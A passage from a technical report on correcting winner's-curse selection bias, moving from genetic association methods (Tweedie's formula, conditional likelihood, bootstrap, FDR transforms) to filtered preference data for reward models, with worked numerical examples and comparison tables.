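Tweedie's formula allows a different amount of shrinkage at each value of z. If p(z) is the density of all the estimates, including those that failed the test, the average true effect behind an estimate of z is

E(μ | z) = z + d/dz log p(z).

To prove the formula, we write p(z) as the integral of g(μ) × φ(z − μ) over μ, where g is the distribution of true effects and φ is the normal density. Differentiating with respect to z multiplies the integrand by μ − z, so p′(z) is p(z) times the average of μ − z among effects that produce an estimate of z. Dividing by p(z) gives the formula.

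Tweedie's formula does not contain the distribution of true effects, so a researcher can calculate the correction from a smoothed histogram of the estimates. If the histogram falls steeply at z, many more estimates lie just below z than just above it, and an estimate of that size is more likely to be a smaller effect pushed up by noise than a larger one pushed down. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) brought the formula into wide use as a correction for the winner's curse. Efron traces its first appearance in print to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins.

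Suppose that 99% of variants have no effect and the effects of the rest are normal with a standard deviation of 3. Tweedie's formula then reduces an estimate of 3 to 0.42, because most estimates of that size come from variants with no effect. It reduces an estimate of 6 only to 5.4, because noise alone almost never produces a 6. If all the effects come from a single normal distribution, the formula gives the constant factor τ²/(1 + τ²) again.

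### Does a Bayesian estimate need a correction for selection?

Both formulas are Bayesian. They combine a prior, the distribution of true effects, with the estimate to get a posterior, which describes how plausible each true effect is given that estimate. Neither formula contains the significance threshold, because z alone determines whether a variant passes, and knowing that it passed adds no information once z is known. If the prior is correct, selection therefore doesn't change a variant's posterior.

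García Rasines and Young warn that this holds only if selection acts on the true effect and the estimate together. It does in a genome-wide study, where each variant has one effect and one estimate, and selection keeps or discards both. It doesn't hold if a researcher repeats a study of the same effect until the result is significant and reports only that result. A small effect seldom reaches significance in one attempt, but any effect will with enough attempts. If τ = 1 and the reported z-value is 2.5, the ordinary posterior mean is 1.25. Allowing for the repeated attempts means dividing the posterior density at each μ by the probability that such an effect reaches significance in a single attempt, which lowers the mean to about 0.74.

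The prior also has to be right. In the earlier population with τ = 1, assuming τ = 3 would shrink estimates by only 10%, and the significant ones would average 2.34 instead of 1.30. Assuming τ = 0.5 would shrink them by 80%, to an average of 0.52. Hayashi (2025) finds that in large-scale problems the results depend heavily on the choice of prior and hyper-prior, a second distribution that some models place on the prior's parameters. Estimating the prior from data, as empirical Bayes methods do, makes it less arbitrary but adds estimation error. Chen, Guan and colleagues therefore report a range for each corrected value in their Medline analysis instead of a single number.

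A researcher with only one estimate can use similar studies to estimate a prior. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn fitted a mixture of four normal distributions to the signal-to-noise ratios of their Cochrane trials. With that mixture as the prior, a z-value of 2 shrinks to about 1.3 and a z-value of 5 to about 4.3. They found that this shrinkage essentially removes the winner's curse across the database. For any one trial, its reliability depends on the assumption that the trial resembles the others, which the researchers expect some Bayesians and some of their critics to reject.

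### Conditional likelihood

Conditional likelihood needs no prior and no other variants, only the estimate, its standard error and the threshold c. Ghosh, Zou and Wright introduced a widely used version in *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans* (2008). Since geneticists report a variant only when |z| is above c, they replace the usual likelihood of μ with the likelihood given that the variant passed:

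L(μ) = φ(z − μ) / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)].

The denominator is the probability that a variant with true effect μ passes. Ghosh and colleagues derived three estimators from this formula:

- the value of μ at which L is highest;
- the mean of μ when L is rescaled into a probability distribution;
- the average of the other two.

*Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* (So, Yip and Sham, 2010) notes that the mean is also the posterior mean under a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally likely. It also describes an estimator that picks the μ for which the observed z would be the median of the estimates that pass. Andrews and Kasy correct published results the same way. The third of the original estimators averages the highest point of L and the mean because the highest point has less error when the true effect is near zero and the mean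 has less when it is larger.

The table gives values from these formulas at the genome-wide threshold of c = 5.45. The last column is the correct average in the example population, where 1% of variants have real effects with a standard deviation of 3.

| Observed z | Highest point of L | Mean | Average of the two | Correct average in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
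| 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.2 |

Conditional likelihood sharply shrinks an estimate just above the threshold but barely changes one far above it. The shrinkage near the threshold is so strong because the method ignores the evidence that passing provides about the size of the effect. A variant with a true effect of 5 passes about a third of the time, while one with a true effect of 0.5 passes about four times in ten million. Passing therefore makes the larger effect far more plausible, unless small effects are roughly a million times more common. Conditional likelihood doesn't account for this evidence or for how common small effects are. García Rasines and Young describe the conditional approach as splitting the data's information into two parts, one that selection uses up and one left for estimation. The part left for estimation is very small when an estimate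 is close to a strict threshold.

### Corrections that use every variant

Ferguson and colleagues applied Tweedie's formula to genetics in 2013. Forde and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Divide the range of z-values into narrow bins and count the variants in each.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts.
3. Take the slope of the curve's logarithm at each variant's z-value and add it to z.

If the curve were exactly right, no other method would have a lower expected squared error over all the variants. The curve is least reliable in the tails, where the significant variants are and the bins are nearly empty. Nearby variants also tend to be inherited together, so one real signal can put a cluster of similar z-values in the tail, and the fitted curve may then have a false bump there. Forde and colleagues tried five remedies. One makes the logarithm of the curve a straight line beyond the tenth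 most extreme z-value on each side, and another never lets the curve rise as z moves away from the center.

Bigdeli, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *A simple yet accurate correction for winner's curse*, adjust p-values instead. They use the standard false-discovery-rate adjustment, which multiplies each p-value by the number of variants and divides it by the variant's rank (a further step keeps the adjusted values in order). They then convert the adjusted p-value back into a z-value with the original sign. If a variant has a p-value of 10⁻⁸ and ranks 50th out of a million, its adjusted p-value is 0.0002, and its z-value falls from 5.73 to 3.72. If it ranked first, its z-value would fall further, to 2.58, because a lone result that strong is more likely to be luck than one of 50.

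The justification for this method is mostly an analogy. Adjusting for multiple tests moves p-values toward 1, and shrinkage moves z-values toward 0, which corresponds to a p-value of 1. The analogy doesn't show that the two movements should be the same size. But in simulations of a trait resembling height, the transformation had lower squared error than competing methods when there were many real signals and a large sample. Its estimates were often more biased than theirs but varied less.

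Bigdeli and colleagues also tested it on schizophrenia. They corrected the results of an early study, then doubled the z-values to predict those of a later study with a sample four times as large. They predicted that 46 regions of the genome would reach significance, compared with 11 in the early study, and 34 of the 46 overlapped regions that the later study reported. But 18 of the 34 lay in a single stretch of chromosome 6, so the matches weren't all independent.

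The bootstrap estimates the bias by repeating the selection on resampled data. Soave, Hayalioglu and Sun (2025), in *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis*, explain the original version, which needs data on individuals. A researcher draws people at random from the sample, with replacement, and runs the whole study on them. For each variant that reaches significance, the researcher estimates the effect once in the drawn group and once in the people left out. The people left out played no part in the selection, so the average difference between the two estimates, over many draws, measures the winner's curse. The researcher subtracts this average from the original estimate.

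Forde and colleagues devised a version that needs only summary statistics:

1. Simulate a new estimate for every variant by adding noise of the right size to its actual estimate.
2. Rank the variants by their simulated z-values.
3. For the variant now in each position, subtract its actual z-value from its simulated one. The difference is the bias at that rank.
4. Smooth these differences and subtract them from the actual z-values of the variants originally at each rank.

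Because of the smoothing, one simulated set of estimates is enough. The method treats the actual estimates as the true effects, although the estimates are more spread out. In the simple normal case, where the error can be calculated, this makes the correction slightly too small. With τ = 1, the bootstrap removes 41% of each estimate instead of the correct 50%. With τ = 3, it removes 9.5% instead of 10%.

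### Replication samples

An independent sample avoids the problem because its estimates had no influence on which variants were selected. This holds only if researchers report the new estimate whether or not it is significant, since dropping failed replications would select on the outcome again. Averaging the estimates from the two samples brings back part of the bias. If the samples are the same size, half of the original bias remains. Some estimators correct for this by adjusting the first sample's estimate before combining the two.

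Some geneticists once thought that only a separate sample could give accurate effect sizes. A team without one can hold back part of its own data, but it then detects fewer variants and estimates their effects less precisely. The statistical corrections are meant to avoid these losses.

### The 2023 comparison

Forde and colleagues first compared the corrections on simulated data, where they knew the true effects. They simulated a million variants in correlated blocks of 100, varying the sample size (30,000 or 300,000 people), the heritability (two levels) and the proportion of variants with real effects (two levels), with 100 datasets for each of the eight combinations. At the genome-wide threshold, the bootstrap reduced the root mean squared error of the significant estimates by 15% on average. The false-discovery-rate transformation and the better versions of empirical Bayes did similarly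 well. In most settings, the conditional likelihood estimators had larger errors than no correction, especially with the larger samples.

The researchers then tested the methods on real UK Biobank data for body mass index (BMI), height and type 2 diabetes. For each trait, they randomly split about 333,000 people into two halves, corrected the estimated effects of the variants that were significant in one half, and used the estimates from the other half as a stand-in for the truth. Swapping the halves gave six tests in total. They scored each method by the average squared difference between its corrected estimates and those from the other half, minus the part expected from noise in that other half. The table shows the results for BMI and height, where lower values are better.

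| Method | BMI 1 | BMI 2 | Height 1 | Height 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.00065 | 0.00148 | 0.00142 | 0.00206 |
| Conditional likelihood, highest point | 0.00167 | 0.00162 | 0.00457 | 0.00408 |
| Conditional likelihood, mean | 0.00071 | 0.00065 | 0.00285 | 0.00239 |
| Conditional likelihood, average of the two | 0.00108 | 0.00103 | 0.00355 | 0.00303 |
| Empirical Bayes, straight-line tails | 0.00036 | 0.00058 | 0.00109 | 0.00146 |
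| False-discovery-rate transformation | 0.00039 | 0.00056 | 0.00115 | 0.00149 |
| Bootstrap | 0.00033 | 0.00057 | 0.00111 | 0.00148 |

The bootstrap cut the error by about 40% on average over these four tests. Empirical Bayes and the false-discovery-rate transformation came so close that Forde and colleagues see no clear winner among the three. Conditional likelihood more than tripled the error in the first height test when it used the highest point of L, but more than halved the error in the second BMI test when it used the mean.

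The diabetes results are much less informative. Only 31 variants were significant in one half and 76 in the other, and the researchers then removed variants that largely duplicated each other, leaving two and four. In the first test, every method did worse than no correction because most of the significant variants happened to have larger estimates in the second half. A follow-up analysis suggested that a study needs at least 30 independent significant signals before empirical Bayes, the bootstrap or the transformation will reliably help.

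With a looser threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁴, every correction method had lower error than no correction in all six tests, and the methods that use every variant reduced the error by 65% to 70% on average. A larger share of the variants that pass a looser threshold have little or no real effect, so almost any shrinkage improves their estimates.

The methods that use every variant probably did better because they estimate how common large effects are. About 70,000 variants passed the genome-wide threshold for height in each half, far more than chance could produce, so an estimate just above the threshold usually reflects a substantial true effect and needs only mild shrinkage. Conditional likelihood corrects each estimate without using the other variants and, as in the example population, shrinks estimates near the threshold much too far. It also can't correct for ranking bias.

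### Low power and rare variants

Two other studies are more favorable to corrections that rely on the threshold. Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, asked whether the winner's curse explains why so many genetic findings fail to replicate. Of 332 papers that had attempted replication, only 100 reported enough data to check, and these covered 1,652 independent findings. Judging by the original effect sizes, 1,498 of the findings should have reached p < 0.05 in the replication sample. After a maximum likelihood correction for the threshold, the prediction fell to 888, and the actual number was 793.

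Most of the remaining gap came from how the studies were run and reported. Some papers looked for an effect in people of one ancestry and tried to replicate it in people of another. Others reported only the maximum replication sample size, even though many variants had data missing for some participants. In the 39 papers without either problem, the corrected effects predicted 458 replications and 457 occurred. But the total can be right even if the individual corrections are poor, because effects shrunk too much can offset effects shrunk too little. Forde and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the individual errors.

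Soave and colleagues tested the bootstrap and conditional likelihood on rare variants. So few people carry each rare variant that geneticists often test all those in a gene together and estimate an average effect. Soave's team simulated a trait in 321 people 2,000 times, kept the runs that were significant at the 5% level, and compared the average estimates with the true effect of one gene. The table shows two of their settings.

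| Power | True effect | No correction | Bootstrap | Conditional likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 76% | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Both corrections removed most of the bias but made the estimates more variable. Combining the reported averages and standard deviations gives a typical error, which correction reduced from 0.40 to 0.26 with either method at 26% power. At 76% power, the typical error rose from 0.28 to 0.33 with the bootstrap and 0.34 with conditional likelihood, because the bias was small enough that the added variability outweighed the benefit of removing it. This may also help explain why conditional likelihood did especially badly in the larger of Forde and colleagues' simulated samples, where power was higher.

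A prior can limit the noise that correction adds. Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011), in *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies*, found that Bayesian estimates varied less than conditional likelihood estimates and were more accurate in studies with low power.

Soave and colleagues also found that selection can make an effect look too small. In one simulated setting, three of a gene's variants raised the trait and a fourth lowered it, with a true effect of −0.93. The fourth variant's estimate averaged −0.94 across all simulations, but only −0.51 in the runs where the gene as a whole reached significance. The combined test adds the effects, so the gene was more likely to reach significance when noise made the opposing effect look smaller. In the same runs, the estimates for the other three variants were too large. Shrinking every estimate toward zero could not have fixed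 both errors.

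## Which corrections carry over to preference data?

Geneticists have an estimate and a standard error for every variant, but preference datasets seldom have either for each pair. If a pair has only one vote, or three unanimous votes, the observed share for A is 0% or 100%, so the log-odds are infinite and have no usable standard error. A reward model instead pools votes across similar pairs, so most corrections have to act on the training loss or on the finished model's scores.

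The errors in votes are also correlated, because several pairs may come from one prompt, annotators have habits, and a language model judge has the same biases on every pair. Suppose 20 annotators each cast 150 votes on one kind of pair, and two votes by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05. The usual formula for clustered samples divides the 3,000 votes by 1 + 149 × 0.05 = 8.45, which leaves the equivalent of about 355 independent votes. The standard errors below are best cases because they assume independent votes.

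In other ways, developers are better off than meta-analysts, because they usually wrote the selection rule, may still have the rejected comparisons, and can buy more votes on the same pairs. But nobody appears to have applied the meta-analytic or genetic corrections to reward-model data. The closest work deals with ties, soft labels and calibration. Figures without a named source are derivations.

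We can compare the corrections on a small dataset of 1,000 pairs of the same kind, with three independent votes on each pair and a true preference for A of 60%. On average, A wins 216 pairs by 3–0 and 432 by 2–1, while B wins 288 by 2–1 and 64 by 3–0. A unanimity filter keeps the 280 pairs decided 3–0, from which an ordinary reward model learns a reward difference of log(216/64) = 1.22 instead of the true log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

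### Keeping the close calls

The simplest correction is to train on everything. If z is the share of a pair's votes that went to A, the loss for soft labels is

−z log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ).

Over many similar pairs, this loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals the average z. In the example, z is 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0 and averages 0.6, so the model learns Δ = 0.405. Training on each vote separately gives the same result if every pair has the same number of votes. Otherwise, separate votes give more weight to pairs with more votes, while soft labels weight all pairs equally.

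For this loss, Liu, Pan and colleagues assume only that the labels on each pair average out to the share of the whole population that prefers A. They prove that any two labeling schemes that meet this assumption have the same expected loss, however many levels each has. A unanimity filter violates the assumption, since the average label among the pairs it keeps is 0.771. They also suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. A developer could then keep such ratings with z = 0.75 instead of dropping them, if annotators can judge how other people would choose.

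The choice of target matters more than the loss function. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the squared difference between predicted and observed shares as its loss, which is also lowest when the prediction equals the average share. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when expert annotators keep disagreeing, the spread of their labels is a much better training target than any single vote, because the disagreement often reflects real ambiguity.

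Declared ties are harder. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena's practice of splitting a tie into two half-weight votes is equivalent to setting z = 0.5, which understates strengths under both of the tie models described earlier. A developer can avoid this by fitting a tie model directly. With Δ as the winner's reward minus the loser's, the Rao-Kupper losses are

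for a win: −log σ(Δ − log θ),

for a tie: −log[(θ² − 1) × σ(Δ − log θ) × σ(−Δ − log θ)].

The Davidson losses are

for a win: log(1 + e^(−Δ) + νe^(−Δ/2)),

for a tie: log(1 + e^(−Δ) + νe^(−Δ/2)) + Δ/2 − log ν.

In both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, training on a win widens the reward gap and training on a tie narrows it. Chen and colleagues point out that ties narrow it more strongly under Rao-Kupper. At a reward gap of 1, with parameters set so that responses with equal rewards tie half the time, the slope of the tie loss is 0.37 for Rao-Kupper and 0.12 for Davidson.

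Chen and colleagues set the tie parameters by hand, which is reasonable for training a better language model but risks inaccurate strength estimates. Suppose that equal pairs tie 20% of the time, so θ is 1.5, and that the true strength is 1. A developer who assumes θ = 3 will estimate a strength of 1.46, because θ = 3 predicts more ties than occur and a stronger preference is needed to fit the shortage. When the ties are in the data, the developer can estimate θ along with the rewards. A single θ may still be too crude, because Tang and colleagues found that ties in arena votes depend more on the prompt than on how close the two language models are in rating. Separate values for different types of prompt would be a sensible start.

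### Putting the selection rule into the loss

Sometimes only the filtered pairs are left, but the developer knows the rule that produced them. Conditional likelihood then has a direct counterpart. Let h(Δ) be the strength that an ordinary reward model would learn from the filtered data when the true strength is Δ. The corrected loss is

−log σ(h(Δ)).

Training still fits h(Δ) to the log-odds of the surviving labels, but the difference between the two rewards is now Δ, the strength before selection.

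For unanimity among n voters, h(Δ) = nΔ, so the loss is −log σ(nΔ). In the example, 3Δ settles at 1.22 and Δ at 0.405. The 280 surviving pairs contain about 62% of the information about Δ in all 3,000 votes, so the corrected estimate loses surprisingly little precision if the correction's assumptions hold.

When every pair has the same n, a developer could get the same rewards by training as usual and dividing the rewards by n. The corrected loss is more useful when n varies, as it does in merged datasets. The multiplier for each pair should then be its vote margin. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the 3–2 splits that NVIDIA reduced to three agreeing ratings would need a multiplier of 1 instead of 3, but someone with only the retained ratings can't tell which pairs these are.

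The correction fails if the votes aren't independent. In the earlier example where three annotators repeat one person's opinion on half of the pairs, an ordinary model learns 0.56 from the unanimous pairs. Dividing by 3 gives 0.19, less than half of the true 0.405. The correction also overshoots if the network can't distinguish pairs with different preferences, such as an equal mix of 90% and 30% preferences for A. The ordinary model then learns 0.79, which the correction reduces to 0.26.

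For dropped ties under Rao-Kupper, the corrected loss is

−log σ(Δ + log((θe^Δ + 1) / (e^Δ + θ))).

With θ = 3 and decisive votes split 81.3% to 18.7%, the correction recovers the true strength of 1. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training on the same votes gives 1.47. Using the Rao-Kupper loss for wins without the tie term gives 2.35, an even larger overestimate, because there are no ties to narrow the gap.

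θ is nearly impossible to learn from the surviving votes. A single kind of pair gives only one number, the split of its decisive votes, and any value of θ can reproduce that split with a suitable strength Δ. The 81.3% split implies a strength of 1.47 if θ = 1 and a strength of 1 if θ = 3, and the implied strength approaches 0.74 as θ grows. In general, we can conclude from the surviving votes only that the true strength is between half the learned value and the full learned value.

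Chains of comparisons provide a little more information. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with a strength of 1, so A beats C with a strength of 2. If θ is 3, A wins 94.3% of the decisive votes against C. Someone who assumed θ = 1 would add the two learned strengths of 1.47 and predict 95.0%. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 8,000 decisive votes between A and C, even if the other two strengths were known exactly. These chains are also rare in preference datasets. A simple remedy is to record how many ties were dropped for each kind of pair. Given a tie share of 41.5%, the Rao-Kupper equations have the single solution θ = 3 and Δ = 1. This remedy still depends on choosing the right tie model.

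The closest published method is the bias correction by Liu, Ge and Zhu, although it addresses the opposite error, the understatement caused by forced choices. Their algorithm enlarges the network's gap before it enters the loss. The likelihood approach instead treats that gap as the true strength and applies their bias formula to it. With θ = 3 and labels split 68.3% to 31.7%, the gap would then settle at the correct value of 1.

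Score thresholds work similarly, but h then depends on the size of the judge's random error. A developer can estimate that error by having the judge rescore the same responses, unless the judge gives the same wrong score each time. If the filter removed every vote for one side, h is infinite at every Δ, so no corrected loss can help.

### Labeling with votes that played no part in selection

A geneticist can avoid the winner's curse by estimating the effect in a new sample. Similarly, a developer can use some votes to select pairs and others to label them. In the example, the developer could keep a pair if its first two votes agree and use the third as the label. This keeps 520 pairs, 312 labeled A and 208 labeled B, so the model learns log-odds of 0.405 for A.

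A more efficient version uses each of the three votes in turn as the label, provided the other two agree. A unanimous pair then contributes all three votes, while a 2–1 pair contributes only the dissenting vote, because only then do the other two agree. The totals are still 936 labels for A and 624 for B, exactly 60:40. Rotating the votes this way reduces the standard error from 0.090 to 0.072 without any new votes.

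If the developer has already used all three votes to select pairs, they can collect a fourth vote on each of the 280 surviving pairs and use it as the label, as in the experiment proposed earlier. As with replication samples, the developer has to use every new vote, whichever response it favors.

New labels correct the strengths of the selected pairs, but they don't restore the original mix of pairs. Suppose A is preferred 90% of the time in half the pairs and 30% of the time in the other half. The first two votes agree more often on the 90% pairs, so more of those are selected. The third votes on the selected pairs then favor A by 65% to 35%, a strength of 0.63. That average is correct for the selected pairs, but it is too high for the full set if the network can't distinguish the two groups.

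Independent labels also don't prevent errors where a model has to extrapolate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a simple model is accurate on most of the data but wrong about a sparse region, which contains the option it rates best. None of the predicted gain is real, even though the analysts split their sample. A reward model trained only on clear pairs could similarly misjudge close ones, and best-of-n sampling would favor the responses it overrates.

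### Recalibrating on a small unfiltered sample

Recalibration leaves the filtered training data alone and corrects the model's output. Using the same kind of fresh votes as the calibration test, the developer divides every reward gap by a temperature T. The value of T is the one that minimizes the average of

−z log σ(Δ/T) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ/T).

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) proposes the equivalent loss for classifiers with any number of categories. In the running example, the best value is T = 3, which turns 1.22 back into 0.405.

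The labels in the calibration sample matter as much as the choice of pairs. If the developer labeled each pair by the majority of three votes, A would win 64.8% of the sample, T would be about 2, and the corrected strength would be 0.61. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* found a related problem in three combinations of dataset and model. After temperature scaling, the error relative to the annotators' actual label shares increased steadily as the annotators disagreed more.

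*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied how severe people consider online bullying, using five labels per comment. It found that recalibrating a model on annotators' label distributions recovered most of the information that majority labels had hidden, and it attributes the improvement to correcting the model's overconfidence. The result is encouraging for reward models, but the study didn't test them. Its task was classification, and its correction was more flexible than a single temperature.

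Like a single calibration slope, a single temperature can't correct uneven inflation. Separate temperatures for topics, data sources or surface features can, but each one requires its own votes. At 500 votes per topic, 20 topics would need 10,000. The temperatures also may not hold on other data. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which fits a separate temperature to each type of question, found that temperatures from its calibration set did not always transfer well to another benchmark. It therefore raised any temperature below one to one, so that calibration could never make predictions more confident. That precaution would do no harm after a unanimity filter, but it would block the correction when coin-flip votes on close pairs have made strengths too small, since turning a learned 0.77 into 1 requires T = 0.77.

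Another option is to use the unfiltered votes during training. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, combine a small set of human labels with many labels from a language model. Earlier methods of this kind add the average loss on the large set and subtract the loss that the model's labels give on the human-labeled pairs, so that the errors in those labels cancel on average. Frankel and colleagues deliberately cancel only part of the bias, because full correction adds noise when human labels are scarce. With abundant AI labels, the best fraction to remove is

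B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the bias in the training gradient, n is the number of human labels and S is the variance in the human-labeled gradient that the AI labels can't explain. If B² equals S/n, half of the bias stays.

They report better results than earlier methods when human feedback is scarce, including with a 3-billion-parameter language model. The same approach could combine a reward model trained on filtered votes with a small unfiltered sample. But a developer who wants correct preference strengths may prefer noisier estimates to ones known to be somewhat exaggerated.

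### The corrections compared

The table shows the results for the running example. The last two columns show the average strength each method would recover if half of the pairs had copied votes, or if the pairs were an equal mix of 90% and 30% preferences that the network can't distinguish. The target is 0.41 throughout.

| Method | New votes | Strength | Standard error | Strength with copied votes | Strength with mixed pairs |
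|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 1.22 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Train on every vote | 0 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Unanimous pairs, rule in the loss | 0 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Two votes select, third labels | 0 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Unanimous pairs, new fourth vote | 280 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Recalibrate on unfiltered votes | 500 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

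Training on every vote is the best choice if all the votes still exist. It has the smallest standard error and doesn't depend on how the annotators' errors are related, although copied votes would make its true standard error larger than the table shows. Putting the filtering rule into the loss is nearly as precise, but the developer can't tell from the filtered data when this correction has gone wrong. The two approaches to filtered data therefore work best together. A developer could train with the corrected loss, then measure the calibration slope on a few hundred unfiltered votes. In the example with copied votes, the slope would be about 2.2, which clearly indicates overcorrection.

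The example also understates the benefit of recalibration. Because it has only one kind of pair, the 500 fresh votes determine the answer and the filtered data contribute nothing. In a real dataset with thousands of kinds of pairs, the filtered data would supply the relative strengths and the fresh votes would only have to set the scale.

### Shrinking noisy votes

Empirical Bayes needs several noisy estimates of comparable quantities. *VPO* (2024) applies a simpler Bayesian version to single pairs before DPO training. It replaces the observed vote share with

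(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c),

where v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the two responses and c sets the amount of shrinkage. With c = 1, a count of 101 to 9 becomes 0.91 and a count of 15 to 14 becomes 0.52.

This is sensible for a pair on its own, but a reward model already pools information across pairs, so shrinking each target first can shrink the strength twice. In the unfiltered example, the targets with c = 1 are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. They average 0.56 instead of 0.6, and the model learns 0.24 instead of 0.405. On the unanimous pairs alone it learns 0.68, which is still too high. Because a fixed c doesn't adjust for the filter, the learned strength can be too low or too high.

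Shrinkage is more promising for a judge's scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* multiplies the measured advantage of the best candidate by a reliability factor, the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. The same factor would apply to the gap between the best and worst of n responses. If real differences and noise have equal variance, the factor is one half, so the developer should halve the measured gap before using it as a margin or a soft label. If all the responses are equally good, the factor is zero, which removes the gap that noise alone created.

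A developer who kept only the scores above a threshold could still estimate the distribution of true gaps with the method that Chen, Guan and colleagues developed for Medline. Its main assumption is that all results above the threshold are equally likely to be included, whatever their size. This is doubtful for journals but true by design for a fixed score cutoff. The uncertainty about small gaps would remain. Since rerunning a judge on the rejected pairs usually takes little compute, developers seem to have little reason to rely on this extrapolation.

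Empirical Bayes is well suited to making separate corrections for many topics. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, estimate win rates for many pairs of language models by combining a model's predictions with a few human votes. For each pair, they use the votes to estimate the prediction's bias, then subtract only part of it. In the simplest version, the fraction subtracted is A/(A + τ²), where A is the variance of the true biases across pairs and τ² is the sampling variance of this pair's bias estimate.

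On filtered data, the method should shrink each topic's estimated bias toward the average bias instead of toward zero, because a filter biases most topics in the same direction. Suppose a reward model predicts 77% for a topic and 50 fresh votes give 60%, an apparent bias of 17 points with a standard error of about 7. If true biases vary across topics with a standard deviation of 5 points around zero, the formula removes 34% of the apparent bias and the corrected prediction is 71%. If they vary by the same amount around an average of 12 points, the corrected prediction is 63%. Ling and colleagues allow for a nonzero average and for a bias distribution of any shape.

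### Reweighting the survivors

Inverse-probability weighting weights each kept observation by one divided by its chance of being kept. If a survey reaches half of the young people and all of the old people it approaches, each young respondent counts twice. In the running example, a vote survives only if the other two voters agree with it, which has probability 0.36 for a vote for A and 0.16 for a vote for B. After weighting, the 648 surviving votes for A count as 1,800 and the 192 for B count as 1,200, which gives the correct 60:40 ratio.

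However, these probabilities depend on the preference that the developer wants to estimate. Calculating the weights from the learned strength of 1.22 gives −1.22 after one round and 3.65 after two, so the estimates diverge. Solving for the strength that agrees with its own weights gives 0.405, but this is equivalent to using the corrected loss for unanimity.

Weighting by observable features of a pair doesn't solve this. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) studied a similar bias in evaluations of language models' written reasoning. Restricting the evaluation to correctly answered problems raised the measured faithfulness from 50.7% to about 58%. Weights based on the number of reasoning steps closed 23% or 34% of that gap, depending on how the researchers estimated the probabilities. Problems with the same number of steps can still differ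 in whether the model answered correctly, just as similar pairs can differ in whether their annotators agreed.

Weighting cannot correct for an outcome that is never kept. If ties are always dropped, a tie's weight would be one divided by zero, and no weights on the decisive votes can recreate it. The same is true of all minority votes when a filter keeps only votes that agree with a fixed reward model.

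A developer can prevent this by keeping a random sample of the rejected pairs. If the filter in the example had kept a random tenth of the 720 split pairs, and each of those 72 pairs counted ten times, the model would learn 0.405 with a standard error of 0.07. This method requires no new votes and no model of how people vote, and it also works for mixed pairs.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) uses weights to account for the difference between the language model that wrote the responses and the one in training, and to help correct errors in the assumed preference model. These weights don't correct for votes that a filter has removed.

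### Label smoothing and fixed margins

Label smoothing also reduces overconfidence, so it can look like a correction for selection. It trains on each label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong:

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The value of ε is the same for every pair and has no connection with the selection rule. A developer can choose it to repair one preference strength, but it will then be wrong for others. In the running example, ε = 0.316 brings the learned preference from 77.1% down to the correct 60%. The same setting gives 68% for preferences that are really 80% or 90%, because smoothing doesn't allow any prediction above 1 − ε.

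Which pairs receive the softer labels also matters. In the soft-label experiment by Lin and colleagues, targets specific to each pair reduced the average reward gap by 10%. Uniform smoothing with the same average softening reduced it by 17%, and randomly reassigning the specific targets to other pairs reduced it by 18%. Smoothing can therefore shrink the gaps overall without correcting the close comparisons.

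Fixed margins are worse, because a positive margin γ changes the loss to −log σ(Δ − γ), which pushes the chosen response further ahead. With γ = 1, the unanimous pairs in the example produce a strength of 1.94 instead of 1.22. A negative margin would reduce the strength, but by at most half, to 0.61, however large the margin.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the margin to each pair, using larger margins for pairs whose rewards are already far apart and smaller ones for close pairs. Sun, Wu and colleagues show that this approximates label smoothing, with stronger smoothing on close pairs, and report an average gain of 4.4% on benchmarks. But the margins depend on the model's current confidence, which the significance filter may already have inflated. Their training pairs were also the best and worst of five responses according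 to a reward model, so both the selection and the margins favored wide gaps.

### Funnel plots and p-curves

Funnel plots and p-curves can at most help detect a filter. In medicine, exaggeration usually decreases as studies get larger, but under a unanimity rule it increases with the number of votes, from 1.22 with three voters to 2.43 with six for the same 60:40 preference. A regression like PET, which extrapolates toward perfect precision, would therefore move the estimate in the wrong direction.

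A p-curve needs a range of p-values, but every pair with three unanimous votes has p = 0.25. A count of vote margins is more informative. If a dataset has three votes on each pair and no 2–1 splits, they were almost certainly removed, just as the missing values in Medline are evidence of selective reporting. The gap doesn't show how many pairs are missing or what their votes were.

### What each correction needs

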